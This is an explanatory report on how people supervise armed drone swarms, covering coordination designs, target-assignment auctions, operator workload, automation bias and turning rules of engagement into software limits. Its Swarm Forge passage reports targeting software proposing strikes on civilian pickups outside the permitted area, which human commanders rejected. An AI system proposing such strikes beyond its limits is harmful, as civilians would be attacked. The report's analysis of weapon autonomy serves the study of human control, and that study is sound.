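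**Consensus.** Every drone receives the order, and the drones exchange messages until their software settles on one plan. They may vote, for instance on which end of the valley to search first, or hold an auction for the strips. No single loss can disable the group, but reaching agreement can take several rounds. Verbruggen notes that people can't easily see a consensus forming, so an operator may struggle to tell whether the swarm is making progress or stuck.

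**Emergent coordination.** Each drone reacts to its neighbours instead of searching an assigned strip. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe suggests rules from a well-known computer model of bird flocks: avoid collisions, regulate speed and stay close to the others. For the valley search, engineers might add a rule to move away from ground that a neighbour has just covered, so that the drones spread out without a plan. Scharre points out that if the drones coordinate only by watching each other, an enemy can't disrupt them by jamming messages between them, because there are none.

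The arrangement affects what an operator can do once the swarm is in the air. Designs vary, but the typical differences are these:

| Arrangement | What the operator can see | What the operator can change | How a stop order works | What fails if a drone or link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | The whole plan, as long as reports arrive | Any drone's task | One message to the controller, which passes it on | Little, unless it is the controller or its link, which can halt the whole swarm |
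| Squad leaders | Each squad's task, and individual drones through their leader | The task of a squad | Through the leaders, for one squad or all | A squad that loses its leader gets no new orders until another drone takes over |
| Consensus | The task and the agreed plan, but hardly the process of agreeing | The task and its priorities | It has to reach every drone, directly or through neighbours | The others share out the work again, but a drone that missed messages may follow an old plan |
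| Emergent | Positions and movements, since there is no plan to display | The rules or the virtual markers | It has to reach every drone, and some may react to neighbours in the meantime | Usually little, though a faulty drone can mislead its neighbours |

Designers can add a separate stop channel to any of these. They also have to consider that false messages could spread from drone to drone, which a later section covers.

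Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared their own list of architectures on resilience, predictability, operator influence, speed and technical sophistication, and none was best on all five. Their rankings are relative judgements, not measurements. They suggest that resilience and speed may matter most when a swarm has to overwhelm air defences, and that predictability may matter more than speed against soft targets.

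Scharre writes that a central planner may find a good enough solution faster than a decentralised swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, who are mostly describing a different delay, expect a shorter wait when an order goes straight to the whole swarm. A central planner can divide up the valley quickly, but it first needs reports from all the drones and then has to send each one its task.

Scharre thinks the best swarm would switch between arrangements, following a central plan while there is enough bandwidth and letting the drones decide locally when there isn't. This makes sense technically, but it would complicate the operator's job. The number of messages needed to stop the swarm could go from one to ten within minutes, so the display would have to show which arrangement was in force.

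### The number of links

One way to coordinate drones is to connect each one to all the others. A group of *n* drones then has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each drone connects to *n* − 1 others and each link is shared by two drones. Ten drones have 45 links, while 100 drones have 4,950, or 110 times as many.

Other arrangements need far fewer links. A controller connected to 99 other drones needs 99. Ten squads of ten need 90 links between leaders and followers, plus 45 if all the leaders are connected to each other, for a total of 135.

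The number of links is only a rough guide to radio traffic, because one broadcast can reach many drones at once. But even small groups can produce too much traffic. Ukrainian drones running Swarmer's software at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, according to an officer quoted in *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. The Economist's *Stronger together* reported in March 2026 that some Ukrainian analysts expected mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because mesh networks, in which drones share data with each other, are difficult to scale up.

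Enloe objects to connecting everything for a different reason. Drones that depend on constant updates become parts of one large machine and may stop working properly when the updates stop. Enloe wants each drone to be able to navigate and avoid collisions by itself and to treat shared data as a bonus.

Designers can reduce traffic by letting drones communicate only with their neighbours, but messages then take longer to reach the whole swarm. In a line of ten drones, a message that enters at one end needs nine hops to reach the other. If that message is an order to stop, the last drone may still be attacking after the first has turned back.

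### A task auction with two drones

A small auction shows how software can divide a task and how much of the result the operator has approved. Suppose an operator orders drones A and B to survey a bridge and a quarry. Each drone's software estimates a score for each trip that combines distance, battery use and risk, with higher scores being worse. Drone B is heavy and would have to climb over a ridge to reach the quarry.

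| | Bridge | Quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 1 | 2 |
| Drone B | 2 | 9 |

In a simple auction, the software offers one location at a time and assigns it to the lowest bidder. It starts with the bridge. Drone A bids 1 and drone B bids 2, so A wins and B has to take the quarry, for which its bid is 9. The total is 10. If A went to the quarry and B to the bridge, each bid would be 2 and the total would be 4.

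The auction produced a poor result because A's bid for the bridge did not reflect the effect of leaving the quarry to B. If the quarry had been offered first, A would have won it with a bid of 2 and B would have taken the bridge, which would have given a better total. The total therefore depends on the order in which the software happens to list the locations.

A better auction compares how many more points each drone would add to the total if it didn't get the bridge. The difference is 1 point for A and 7 for B, so B should get the bridge. Software can also compare every possible division. There are only two with two drones and two locations, but 3,628,800 with ten of each. Known algorithms find the division with the lowest total without trying them all, but they need either all the scores in one place or more messages between the drones.

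Which assignment has the lowest total also depends on the formula used to calculate the points. A commander who urgently needs a picture of the bridge might prefer to send A there, despite the higher total. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe swarms that work towards a goal written as a formula, such as minimising the damage to a ship from small attack boats, and choose the actions that score best. Whoever writes such a formula has to decide how much weight to give a lost drone compared with a minute's delay or a less certain identification, and the operator may never see those weights.

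When the operator presses "survey both", they approve the two locations, the use of both drones and any limits on the mission's area or time, but not which drone goes where, the order of the auction or how battery use is weighed against risk. They may not know that a better division, totalling 4 points, was available. This hardly matters for two unarmed scouts, because either division produces the same pictures and the worse one mainly wastes battery.

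Which drone goes to which target can matter a great deal if the drones are armed. Suppose that B carries the larger warhead and that there are houses next to the bridge. The most efficient division sends B to the bridge. An operator who pressed "attack both" has approved a strike there, but may not have considered what the larger warhead would do to the houses. The law of war forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the expected harm depends partly on the weapon. An operator who approves a target without knowing the weapon may therefore lack information needed to weigh that harm.

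Designers can have the screen show which drone is going where and request approval again if an assignment changes. They can also set the software from the start not to use the larger warhead at the bridge. Requesting approval again is safer when the situation is unclear, but it takes time and needs a working link, and with fifty drones the operator might do little except answer these requests.

### Swarmer's software in Ukraine

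Swarmer's software divides tasks among drones in combat, though in small groups. A September 2025 report republished by To Vima describes a common mission against a Russian trench, using one reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage when they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the software determines which bomber releases its bombs and when. It can also adapt if, for example, one drone runs out of battery.

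The mission takes a planner, an operator and a navigator. The Ukrainian officer in the report said it would take nine people without the software. The officer's unit had used the system more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used up to eight, and the company had tested 25.

"You set the target and the drones do the rest," said Swarmer's co-founder Serhii Kupriienko. He explained in *Рои дронов*, an interview with the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, that the software accounts for restrictions, priorities and changes in the situation without direct human intervention. People still have to supply the restrictions and priorities, so the planner may make some of the most important decisions before the operator touches the controls.

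The description of the trench mission does not make clear when the operator approves the attack. The operator might order it after seeing the trench on the reconnaissance drone's video, which would mean approving a specific target. Or the operator might give the order in advance, so that the attack starts when the software recognises a position. The operator would then have approved a zone and a type of target, and the weapon would probably count as autonomous under the US definition.

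The company's statements support the first reading. Swarmer told the newspaper that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, and blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) quotes Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, as saying that people should remain in control. Both attack modes described earlier also leave the choice of target to a person. This is fairly good evidence of how the company intends the software to work, but weaker evidence of how every unit uses it.

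Drones in another Ukrainian system, Pasika, navigate to an area on their own and circle there until they get an instruction to strike targets the operator has identified. This separates sending the group from ordering the attack, which makes the moment of approval easier to identify. However, the wait uses battery power and gives the enemy more time to notice the drones.

### Auterion's tank demonstration

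The US company Auterion demonstrated a more direct interface on a Maryland farm in 2026. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of an article by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, describes five small quadcopters taking off and forming a V. Their target was a working British Cold War tank across a cornfield. The operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera, marked five groups of pixels on the tank, flipped up a red safety cover and pressed one button.

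From then on the drones flew autonomously. Each had locked on to its own patch of the tank and would have followed it if it had moved. They flew 200 metres and hit the tank's side one after another. One drone caught fire, but the tank survived because the drones carried chalk charges instead of explosives.

The operator had approved the tank, the five points of impact and the moment of attack. There are 120 ways to match five drones to five points, but all of them hit the same tank in the same places, so leaving the choice to software takes little control away from the person responsible. The marking depends on the operator having correctly identified what is in the picture. The operator also has little time to reconsider, since a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres in ten seconds, and the article mentions no further human step after the button is pressed.

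Auterion's swarming software, Nemyx, can also handle several targets. According to Auterion, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets in a live-fire test in Florida in January 2026. Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* describes an exercise in which an operator marked four vehicles and the drones engaged them independently. In another demonstration, with ten drones of different types, people set the target while Nemyx handled timing and target allocation, according to Resilience Media.

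Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told The Economist that Nemyx attacks targets in order of priority and that another drone automatically takes over if one is lost. As long as there are enough drones for every marked target, the replacement doesn't change which targets are struck. With four targets and three drones, one target is left out, and the priority list determines which. The replacement drone may also carry a different warhead or arrive from another direction, as in the bridge example.

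In a related trial in June 2026, a competition called Swarm Forge, the Pentagon tested whether drones from several companies could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. According to InternetUA, the software on some drones proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated operating area. A defence official thought the recognition software had reverted to earlier training with white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert.

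Human commanders rejected the proposals. If they had only approved a group task such as "attack enemy vehicles in this area", nobody would have considered each pickup separately. The pickups were outside the area, so the software's limits should have excluded them anyway, but those limits had evidently not worked at the proposal stage. Meier says that for now a human commander always checks targets the AI selects, although the technology can already carry out the whole process without one. Auterion's drones in Ukraine attack autonomously but one at a time, so the company's swarm interface has been used much less in combat than Swarmer's.

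### Mission-type orders

A mission-type order states what subordinates must achieve and why, and leaves the method to them. An example is "Keep the enemy from crossing the river tonight, so that the brigade can withdraw." If the enemy turns up at another bridge, the company commander who received this order can move there without asking permission.

Enloe, a US Air Force captain and engineer, wants swarms to work similarly. In drone light shows, a central system directs every drone's movement. This is precise, but Enloe argues that it contradicts Air Force doctrine, which calls for decentralised execution. It also requires a constant stream of instructions. A human pilot who loses satellite navigation can follow a coastline, and knows without being told not to fly into the formation leader. Drones that could manage comparable tasks alone would still be useful when communications failed. Enloe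 accepts that the result may be less precise, but considers this a reasonable trade-off in war.

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, supports this with the example of the Normandy landings of 1944. The airdrop scattered Allied paratroopers and wrecked their detailed plans, but the Germans found it nearly impossible to counter small groups of soldiers all around them. According to Scharre, the paratroopers needed only simple guidance, such as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you".

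The example also shows why such orders are hard to give to machines. Taken literally, that guidance would allow paratroopers to shoot every French farmer they met. It worked because the soldiers already knew much that it left out, including who was an enemy and what soldiers may not do. A drone has only the information its programmers and planners have put into it, so a short order to a swarm needs a long list of definitions and prohibitions behind it.

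Critics argue that mission-type orders to swarms hide decisions from the person accountable for them. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, argues that emergent behaviour makes it questionable to hold a human "on the loop" responsible, because neither supervision nor programming in advance can eliminate the risk of unintended engagements. A small change can affect the whole group unexpectedly. Verbruggen thinks that people must remain fully accountable for what these systems do, but doubts that it is fair to place that burden on an operator struggling to control the weapon.

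Hälterlein cites Arquilla and Ronfeldt, two US analysts who promoted swarming as a tactic around 2000 but thought that someone in a military swarm had to keep "topsight", an overall view of the situation. Swarms in nature don't have it, but a military force without it may be inefficient or indecisive.

Commanders have always been responsible for subordinates whose decisions they can't see, and the company commander at the river makes dozens of choices that the brigade never hears about. But a company commander can question an order, notice that the situation no longer fits the order's purpose and face a court martial afterwards. If software misreads a situation, responsibility falls on the operator, the commander or the people who built and approved the system, and each may have known only part of what led to the mistake.

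The objection is strongest for emergent swarms that select their own targets, and much weaker for five drones that hit five marked points on one tank. Mission-type orders seem easier to defend when the choices hidden from the operator concern only routes, spacing or which scout photographs the target than when the software also chooses what to attack or which weapon to use near houses. The distinction isn't always clear, because a route can take an armed drone over a school, but it gives designers a reasonable starting point for deciding what the operator must see.

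Scharre also suggests dividing the human work. One person could monitor the condition of the vehicles, another could set goals, and a third could approve high-risk actions such as the use of force. The person approving attacks could then give each decision more attention, though this would reduce the savings in staff.

Verbruggen mentions that a system could also log every decision for operators to assess afterwards. For the auction, the log would include the bids, the order of the locations and the reason B went to the bridge. If it also recorded what was on the operator's screen, investigators could tell whether the operator knew about the larger warhead before approving the attack.

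## How many drones one person can supervise

With group orders and automatic task division, the operator does not have to fly each drone, but someone still has to notice problems, change tasks and, if the drones are armed, approve targets. This work takes time, and human-robot interaction researchers have been trying since the early 2000s to estimate how many robots one person can handle.

### The fan-out estimate

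Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, linked it to neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. The estimate also needs the interaction time, which is how long the operator spends on one robot before leaving it alone again. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as the sum of the two times divided by the interaction time, which is the same as:

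fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a scout drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 15 seconds to give one. The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can supervise, is then 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or five. The operator instructs the first drone from 0 to 15 seconds, the second from 15 to 30, and finishes with the fifth at 75 seconds, just as the first needs a new instruction. Each drone takes up 20% of the operator's time, so five take up all of it.

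The estimate rises if the drones can manage alone for longer or if the operator needs less time for each. With a neglect time of two minutes, the same operator could run nine drones. If the interface instead cut the interaction to five seconds, they could run 13. The biggest gain comes from addressing many drones at once. If one 15-second order serves ten drones, each accounts for only 1.5 seconds, and the formula gives 41. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey, describes experiments in which people directed the whole group, and neither their workload nor the number of instructions changed much as the swarm grew.

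Measured values are usually lower. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had people assign goals to simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which also found no such plateau in some tasks. Other early work put the limit at eight to twelve robots.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the common formulas overestimate fan-out, partly because "neglect time" mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long the operator thinks it can. In the example above, a nervous operator who checks each drone after 30 seconds can run only three. An operator who trusts the drones for two minutes might take on nine, but each drone would then spend its second minute working badly or not at all.

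### When several drones need attention at once

The schedule for five drones works only if they need help at different times. If all five need help at the same moment, the last one waits 60 seconds before the operator starts on it. At 20 metres per second, it flies 1.2 kilometres in that time.

Queues also form without such a coincidence. If the two times keep the same averages but vary at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 19 seconds. The operator is still idle for about a fifth of the time, but can't save those seconds for moments when three drones need attention at once.

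In combat, requests are likely to bunch together because they often have a common cause. A jammer affects every drone in the same valley, and a gust of wind hits them all within seconds. The average load is therefore a poor measure of how many drones an operator can safely run. In a simulation with several operators, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that people may be more effective when working below their maximum capacity.

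Fan-out also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. An operator may need 15 seconds either to tell a scout drone to search the next field or to decide whether a truck is a lawful target, but a hurried mistake about the truck can kill people.

### Six seconds per target

One person can give an order to ten drones as quickly as to one. But approving ten targets takes longer than approving one, because each may be a different kind of object with different people near it. If a swarm's software proposes 20 targets in two minutes, the operator has at most six seconds for each, even with no other tasks and no delay between images.

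In six seconds, a trained person can probably recognise a tank in a clear image. They are unlikely to also look for houses on the map, check how old the image is and which warhead the software has assigned, and compare all of this with the rules of engagement. Some things cannot be determined from the image, such as whether a covered truck is carrying shells or a family. The table shows how quickly longer checks use up the two minutes.

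| Time per check | Targets one person can check in two minutes | Targets left unchecked | People needed to check all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| 30 seconds | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 18 | 10 |

Suppose a swarm proposes 20 attacks, two of them wrong, and the operator has time to check four, chosen at random. If each attack needs approval, the swarm holds fire on the other 16 targets, and some of them may escape. If the operator can only veto, the swarm attacks those 16, and even an operator who never misjudged a target would on average stop fewer than one of the two wrong attacks.

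An experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, gives some idea of what people can do in a few seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets to sort pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. In practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, the cadets averaged 77% correct. In the main rounds they had ten or seven seconds, with part of the aircraft hidden. Experienced operators would presumably do better than these cadets, who were new to the task. But the task was also easier than a swarm operator's, because the cadets only had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy.

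Reports from real wars are less certain. According to early accounts of Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to generate targets, officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues consider those accounts probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders had decided how much error to tolerate before any officer looked at a particular name.

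### Automation bias

People also check less well when software has already given them an answer. This tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it, is called automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can weaken a person's ability to control a system meaningfully. Their case studies include Army and Navy air defence incidents.

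The West Point experiment measured the effect directly. Each cadet identified an aircraft, received a recommended answer from an adviser, and could then keep or change their own. The advice supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and it was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education from an earlier experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*).

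On the easier pictures, where participants could work out the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

That is fairly encouraging for military training, though the study's design probably helped, because every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A swarm operator may see the software's label first and never form an independent opinion that could conflict with it.

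The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the testing matches the conditions of the mission. But a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied, so a long run of correct proposals leaves an operator badly prepared for a wrong one.

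People can also trust software too little. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets failed to follow correct advice in about 44% of trials. That figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust, because it seems to include those who were already right and kept their answer. The number of trials it covers is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

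Experienced professionals make similar mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but in about 7% of cases it turned a correct judgment into a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, as the experts relied more on the AI. This suggests that, for a swarm operator with six seconds per target, the severity of mistakes matters as well as their number.

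There is much less evidence on supervisors who can only veto. Researchers distinguish errors of commission (acting on bad advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because the system raised no alarm). The West Point experiment could measure only commission. A supervisor with a veto mainly risks omission, since a wrong attack goes ahead if they do nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A supervisor might therefore feel less responsible for an attack they failed to stop than for one they approved, and watch less carefully. This is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment with a real veto task.

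### The OFFSET field trials

The best-known evidence that one person can run a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a five-year DARPA programme that held field exercises at US Army urban training sites. It aimed to deploy up to 250 air and ground robots across about ten city blocks. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team's "swarm commander" in the final exercise, when more than 100 vehicles were deployed at the same time.

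The commander wore a virtual reality headset and chose "plays" from a playbook like the one described earlier. The software sent each play to many vehicles and handled routine problems. For example, when a drone's battery ran low, the software sent out a replacement and brought the first drone back. In fan-out terms, the plays cut interaction time and the automatic replacements lengthened neglect time.

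Adams collected data for about ten days. Physiological sensors gave an objective estimate of the commander's workload, and every ten minutes the commander also rated their own workload, stress or fatigue. The sensor-based estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. Adams said in an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, that the peaks typically lasted three to five minutes. They tended to occur in stressful conditions, such as a day with winds of 29 miles per hour. Workload also rose while the commander was preparing a play and dropped once the vehicles had received it.

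Adams concluded that one person can do this job. The result is convincing evidence that one person can task and monitor the swarm, but weaker evidence about the use of force. The study followed a single team whose members had helped to build the system, and completing a mission doesn't show that the commander could have judged 20 targets well during a five-minute peak. In war, those peaks would probably come when the swarm was finding targets.

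### The Army's 2026 simulation

A study published by the Army Research Laboratory on 30 September 2026 involved more people and fewer machines. According to Military Times, 13 soldiers operated a mixed air and ground formation during a two-week simulation. The formation consisted of a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a next-generation Army aircraft and "launched effects", which are small drones released from a larger vehicle or aircraft. People also controlled the opposing force, so the enemy could adapt.

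The soldiers learned quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating. The workload they reported stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The researchers took this as a sign that soldiers could work with such a formation without an unsustainable mental burden, at least under the conditions tested.

This is weak evidence of how many drones one person can supervise, because 13 people shared the work. It is more relevant to how the Army may use these systems, with several soldiers who can help each other when one gets busy. Another of the laboratory's studies, on reconnaissance, listed trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load as problems that still needed research.

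### What a workload rating cannot show

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, in which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. It is a reasonable measure of how hard a task felt, but an operator who approved the wrong building as a target and never learned of the mistake may report low frustration and good performance.

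Low workload ratings can be a warning sign. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) summarises research in which performance fell at both very high and very low workload. People with too little to do become less alert and lose track of what the system is doing. A stable rating in a complex mission doesn't show on its own whether the soldiers were coping well or had stopped checking some of what the machines did.

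Reported workload can also change without a matching change in accuracy. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes two online studies in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. When the swarm shrank slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than if it had been the smaller size all along, but their accuracy hardly changed. When the swarm grew by eight or more drones, accuracy fell and the difference in reported workload largely disappeared, so a commander relying on the ratings could have missed the drop in accuracy.

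The participants were members of the public with a simple task, and software could often report a missing drone automatically, so their results don't show how large a military swarm should be. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define a general limit on the size of swarm people can manage, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

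The Pentagon is now trying to put a whole mixed fleet under one person. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which adapts commercial technology for military use, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in launching a competition with up to $100 million in prizes. They want an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of many types (DIU, 2026). Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one.

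Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Autonomous Warfare Group at the time, wanted people to command the fleet in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. These aims can conflict because a short instruction, like a mission-type order, leaves a lot to interpretation, in this case by the software. An operator can save time by saying "stop anything heading north", but won't know what they have ordered unless they see whether the software takes "stop" to mean block, report or attack.

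On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had moved forward. In Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, an official in the Pentagon's office for uncrewed systems, says the technology would "cut operator workload". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced workload. The department plans to publish results after the competition, so for now the claim is supported only by statements from the people running the programme.

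### Whether better interfaces solve the problem

There is good evidence that the interface affects how hard a swarm is to supervise. In an experiment in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a simulated swarm either by remote control or through a helper robot that herded it like a sheepdog. The helper reduced average reported workload from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. According to the paper, short, game-like trials can make differences in such ratings harder to detect, so the real benefit may be larger. OFFSET's designers also found that it helped to hide unimportant details and use symbols that showed at a glance when a vehicle was in trouble.

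A good interface could also speed up target approval by putting the image, its age, the nearby houses and the assigned warhead on one screen, so that the operator doesn't spend 20 of their 30 seconds searching for this information. It could show the most doubtful proposals first. AI advice improved the pathologists' results overall, and it could plausibly do the same for a careful operator.

But an interface can only display what the force knows. If no sensor has seen inside the farmhouse, a clearer picture of its roof won't help. Making approval easy also conflicts with making it careful. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. That takes effort, which a programme that rewards lower workload is trying to remove. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop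 and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise argues that the main danger of military AI lies more in how people use and over-rely on it than in the technology itself.

The time an interface saves may not be used to make better decisions. If it cuts a check from 30 seconds to 15, the operator can still spend 30 seconds on each target, or the commander can assign them twice as many targets. Military programmes that value speed and numbers have a strong reason to choose more targets, and the US judgment standard sets no minimum time per target.

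Better interfaces seem likely to solve much of the problem of directing and monitoring a large swarm, but much less of the problem of judging what it should attack. A fair test of an operator's judgment would mix wrong targets in with the right ones and count how many wrong ones the operator rejects at different speeds. Designers could then stop the software from proposing targets faster than people can check them. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one person can approve at most two attacks a minute, however many drones are waiting. A commander who wants to attack faster would need more people to approve targets, or would have to admit that the software is making some of the decisions.

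## How rules of engagement become limits in software

A swarm's software can apply only the parts of the rules of engagement that people have turned into coordinates, times, lists and stored images, whereas a soldier hears the rules in a briefing and applies them to whatever turns up. These settings form the swarm's operating limits: the area, time, target types and permitted actions within which the software should keep it.

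Governments rarely publish real rules of engagement, so the eight rules below are invented. They apply to a mission in which ten armed drones must destroy rocket launchers in a valley.

| Rule of engagement | Limit in the software | Does it translate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack only in the valley, east of the river | Geofence: a boundary on the map outside which the drones may not attack | Yes, with a margin for errors in position |
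| 2. Attack only between 06:00 and 09:00 | Time window | Yes |
| 3. Attack only enemy rocket launchers | Permitted target types: stored descriptions of launchers | "Rocket launcher" does, "enemy" mostly doesn't |
| 4. Attack nothing at the clinic or the dam, or within 500 metres of the village | No-strike list: coordinates with a margin around each place | Yes, for places on the list |
| 5. Get the company commander's approval before any attack on the main road | Fresh approval: the drone holds fire and sends a request | Yes, while the link works |
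| 6. You may also attack anyone who shows hostile intent towards friendly troops | Only rough stand-ins, such as speed and direction | No |
| 7. Do not attack anyone who is surrendering | Only some visible signs, such as raised hands | No |
| 8. Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive | Only a fixed cap, such as no people within 100 metres | No |

The first five rules can be written as software settings, though imperfectly. For each of the last three, either a person has to apply the rule at the time or the commander has to replace it with a cruder limit.

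### The lines that translate

Even with a geofence, engineers must decide which positions to check. A drone on the permitted bank of the river can hit a vehicle on the other bank, so the software has to compare both the drone's position and the target's with the boundary. Both positions are estimates. Suppose the drone's position may be wrong by 30 metres and the target's by another 50, and the warhead can injure people 100 metres away. If rule 4 means that nobody within 500 metres of the village should be at risk, the software needs a boundary 680 metres out. Rule 4 doesn't specify these margins, so someone has to choose them.

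Software that misidentifies an object can also misjudge its location. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* explains that a drone without a depth sensor can estimate distance from an object's known size and how large it looks in the image. If the software mistakes a four-metre van for an eight-metre launcher, it will place the van twice as far away as it is, which could put it on the wrong side of a boundary.

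The time window is simpler, but "until 09:00" could mean that an attack must start by then or finish by then. If it must finish by 09:00 and the final approach takes 40 seconds, the software must block new attacks after 08:59:20.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, describes software that compares each object with a library of approved target types and attacks only if it finds a match. A library can describe the shape of a launcher, but both armies may use the same model. Engineers could treat any launcher that doesn't send a friendly identification signal as hostile, but then an allied launcher with a broken transmitter becomes a permitted target.

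A no-strike list protects only the places that somebody has entered correctly. The Iranian school described earlier reportedly had an outdated military label, so software relying on that label would not have ruled it out as a target. Ambulances move, so a list of coordinates can't protect them. Requests for fresh approval have a similar weakness. Software can easily check on a map whether a target is on the main road, but if the rule is to request approval whenever civilians are nearby, a drone that fails to detect the civilians sends no request.

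UN negotiators have considered many of the same settings. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the expert group's 2023 report, which called on states to limit the target types, duration and scope of operations. A later draft, CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), also listed the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously. That limit is awkward for a swarm. If a commander allows ten drones three attacks in total, they need a shared count, and a drone that misses a message may still show one attack remaining after the swarm has used all three. Allowing three drones one attack each is safer, but the swarm may then have to wait for a drone that still has permission to reach the target.

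The settings may also reflect another country's rules. A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, says that in practice, Australian commanders who deploy with allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. It suggests that the legal officer ask before each AI-recommended strike whether Australian rules of engagement authorise it.

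### The lines that do not translate

Behind many of these rules are three legal duties that apply to any attack.

- **Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objects, and sparing civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. It also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
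- **Precaution** means taking feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and cancelling an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

US rules define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may notice that the driver looks lost, or that the road has no earlier turning. Software can measure that the car is 200 metres away and moving at 70 km/h. A programmer could define hostile intent by those two figures, but an ambulance rushing to an emergency would also meet that definition.

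Some signs of surrender are visible. The Cove mentions Australian research from 2018 on "minimally-just autonomy", a minimum ethical standard that would require a weapon to recognise and avoid attacking protected objects and people who signal surrender. Recognising a white flag or raised hands would be better than ignoring them, but soldiers can also surrender in ways that are missing from the training images. A crew running from a tank may be surrendering or may be fetching another weapon. There is also little time to tell the difference, because a drone diving at 20 metres per second covers the last 100 metres in five seconds.

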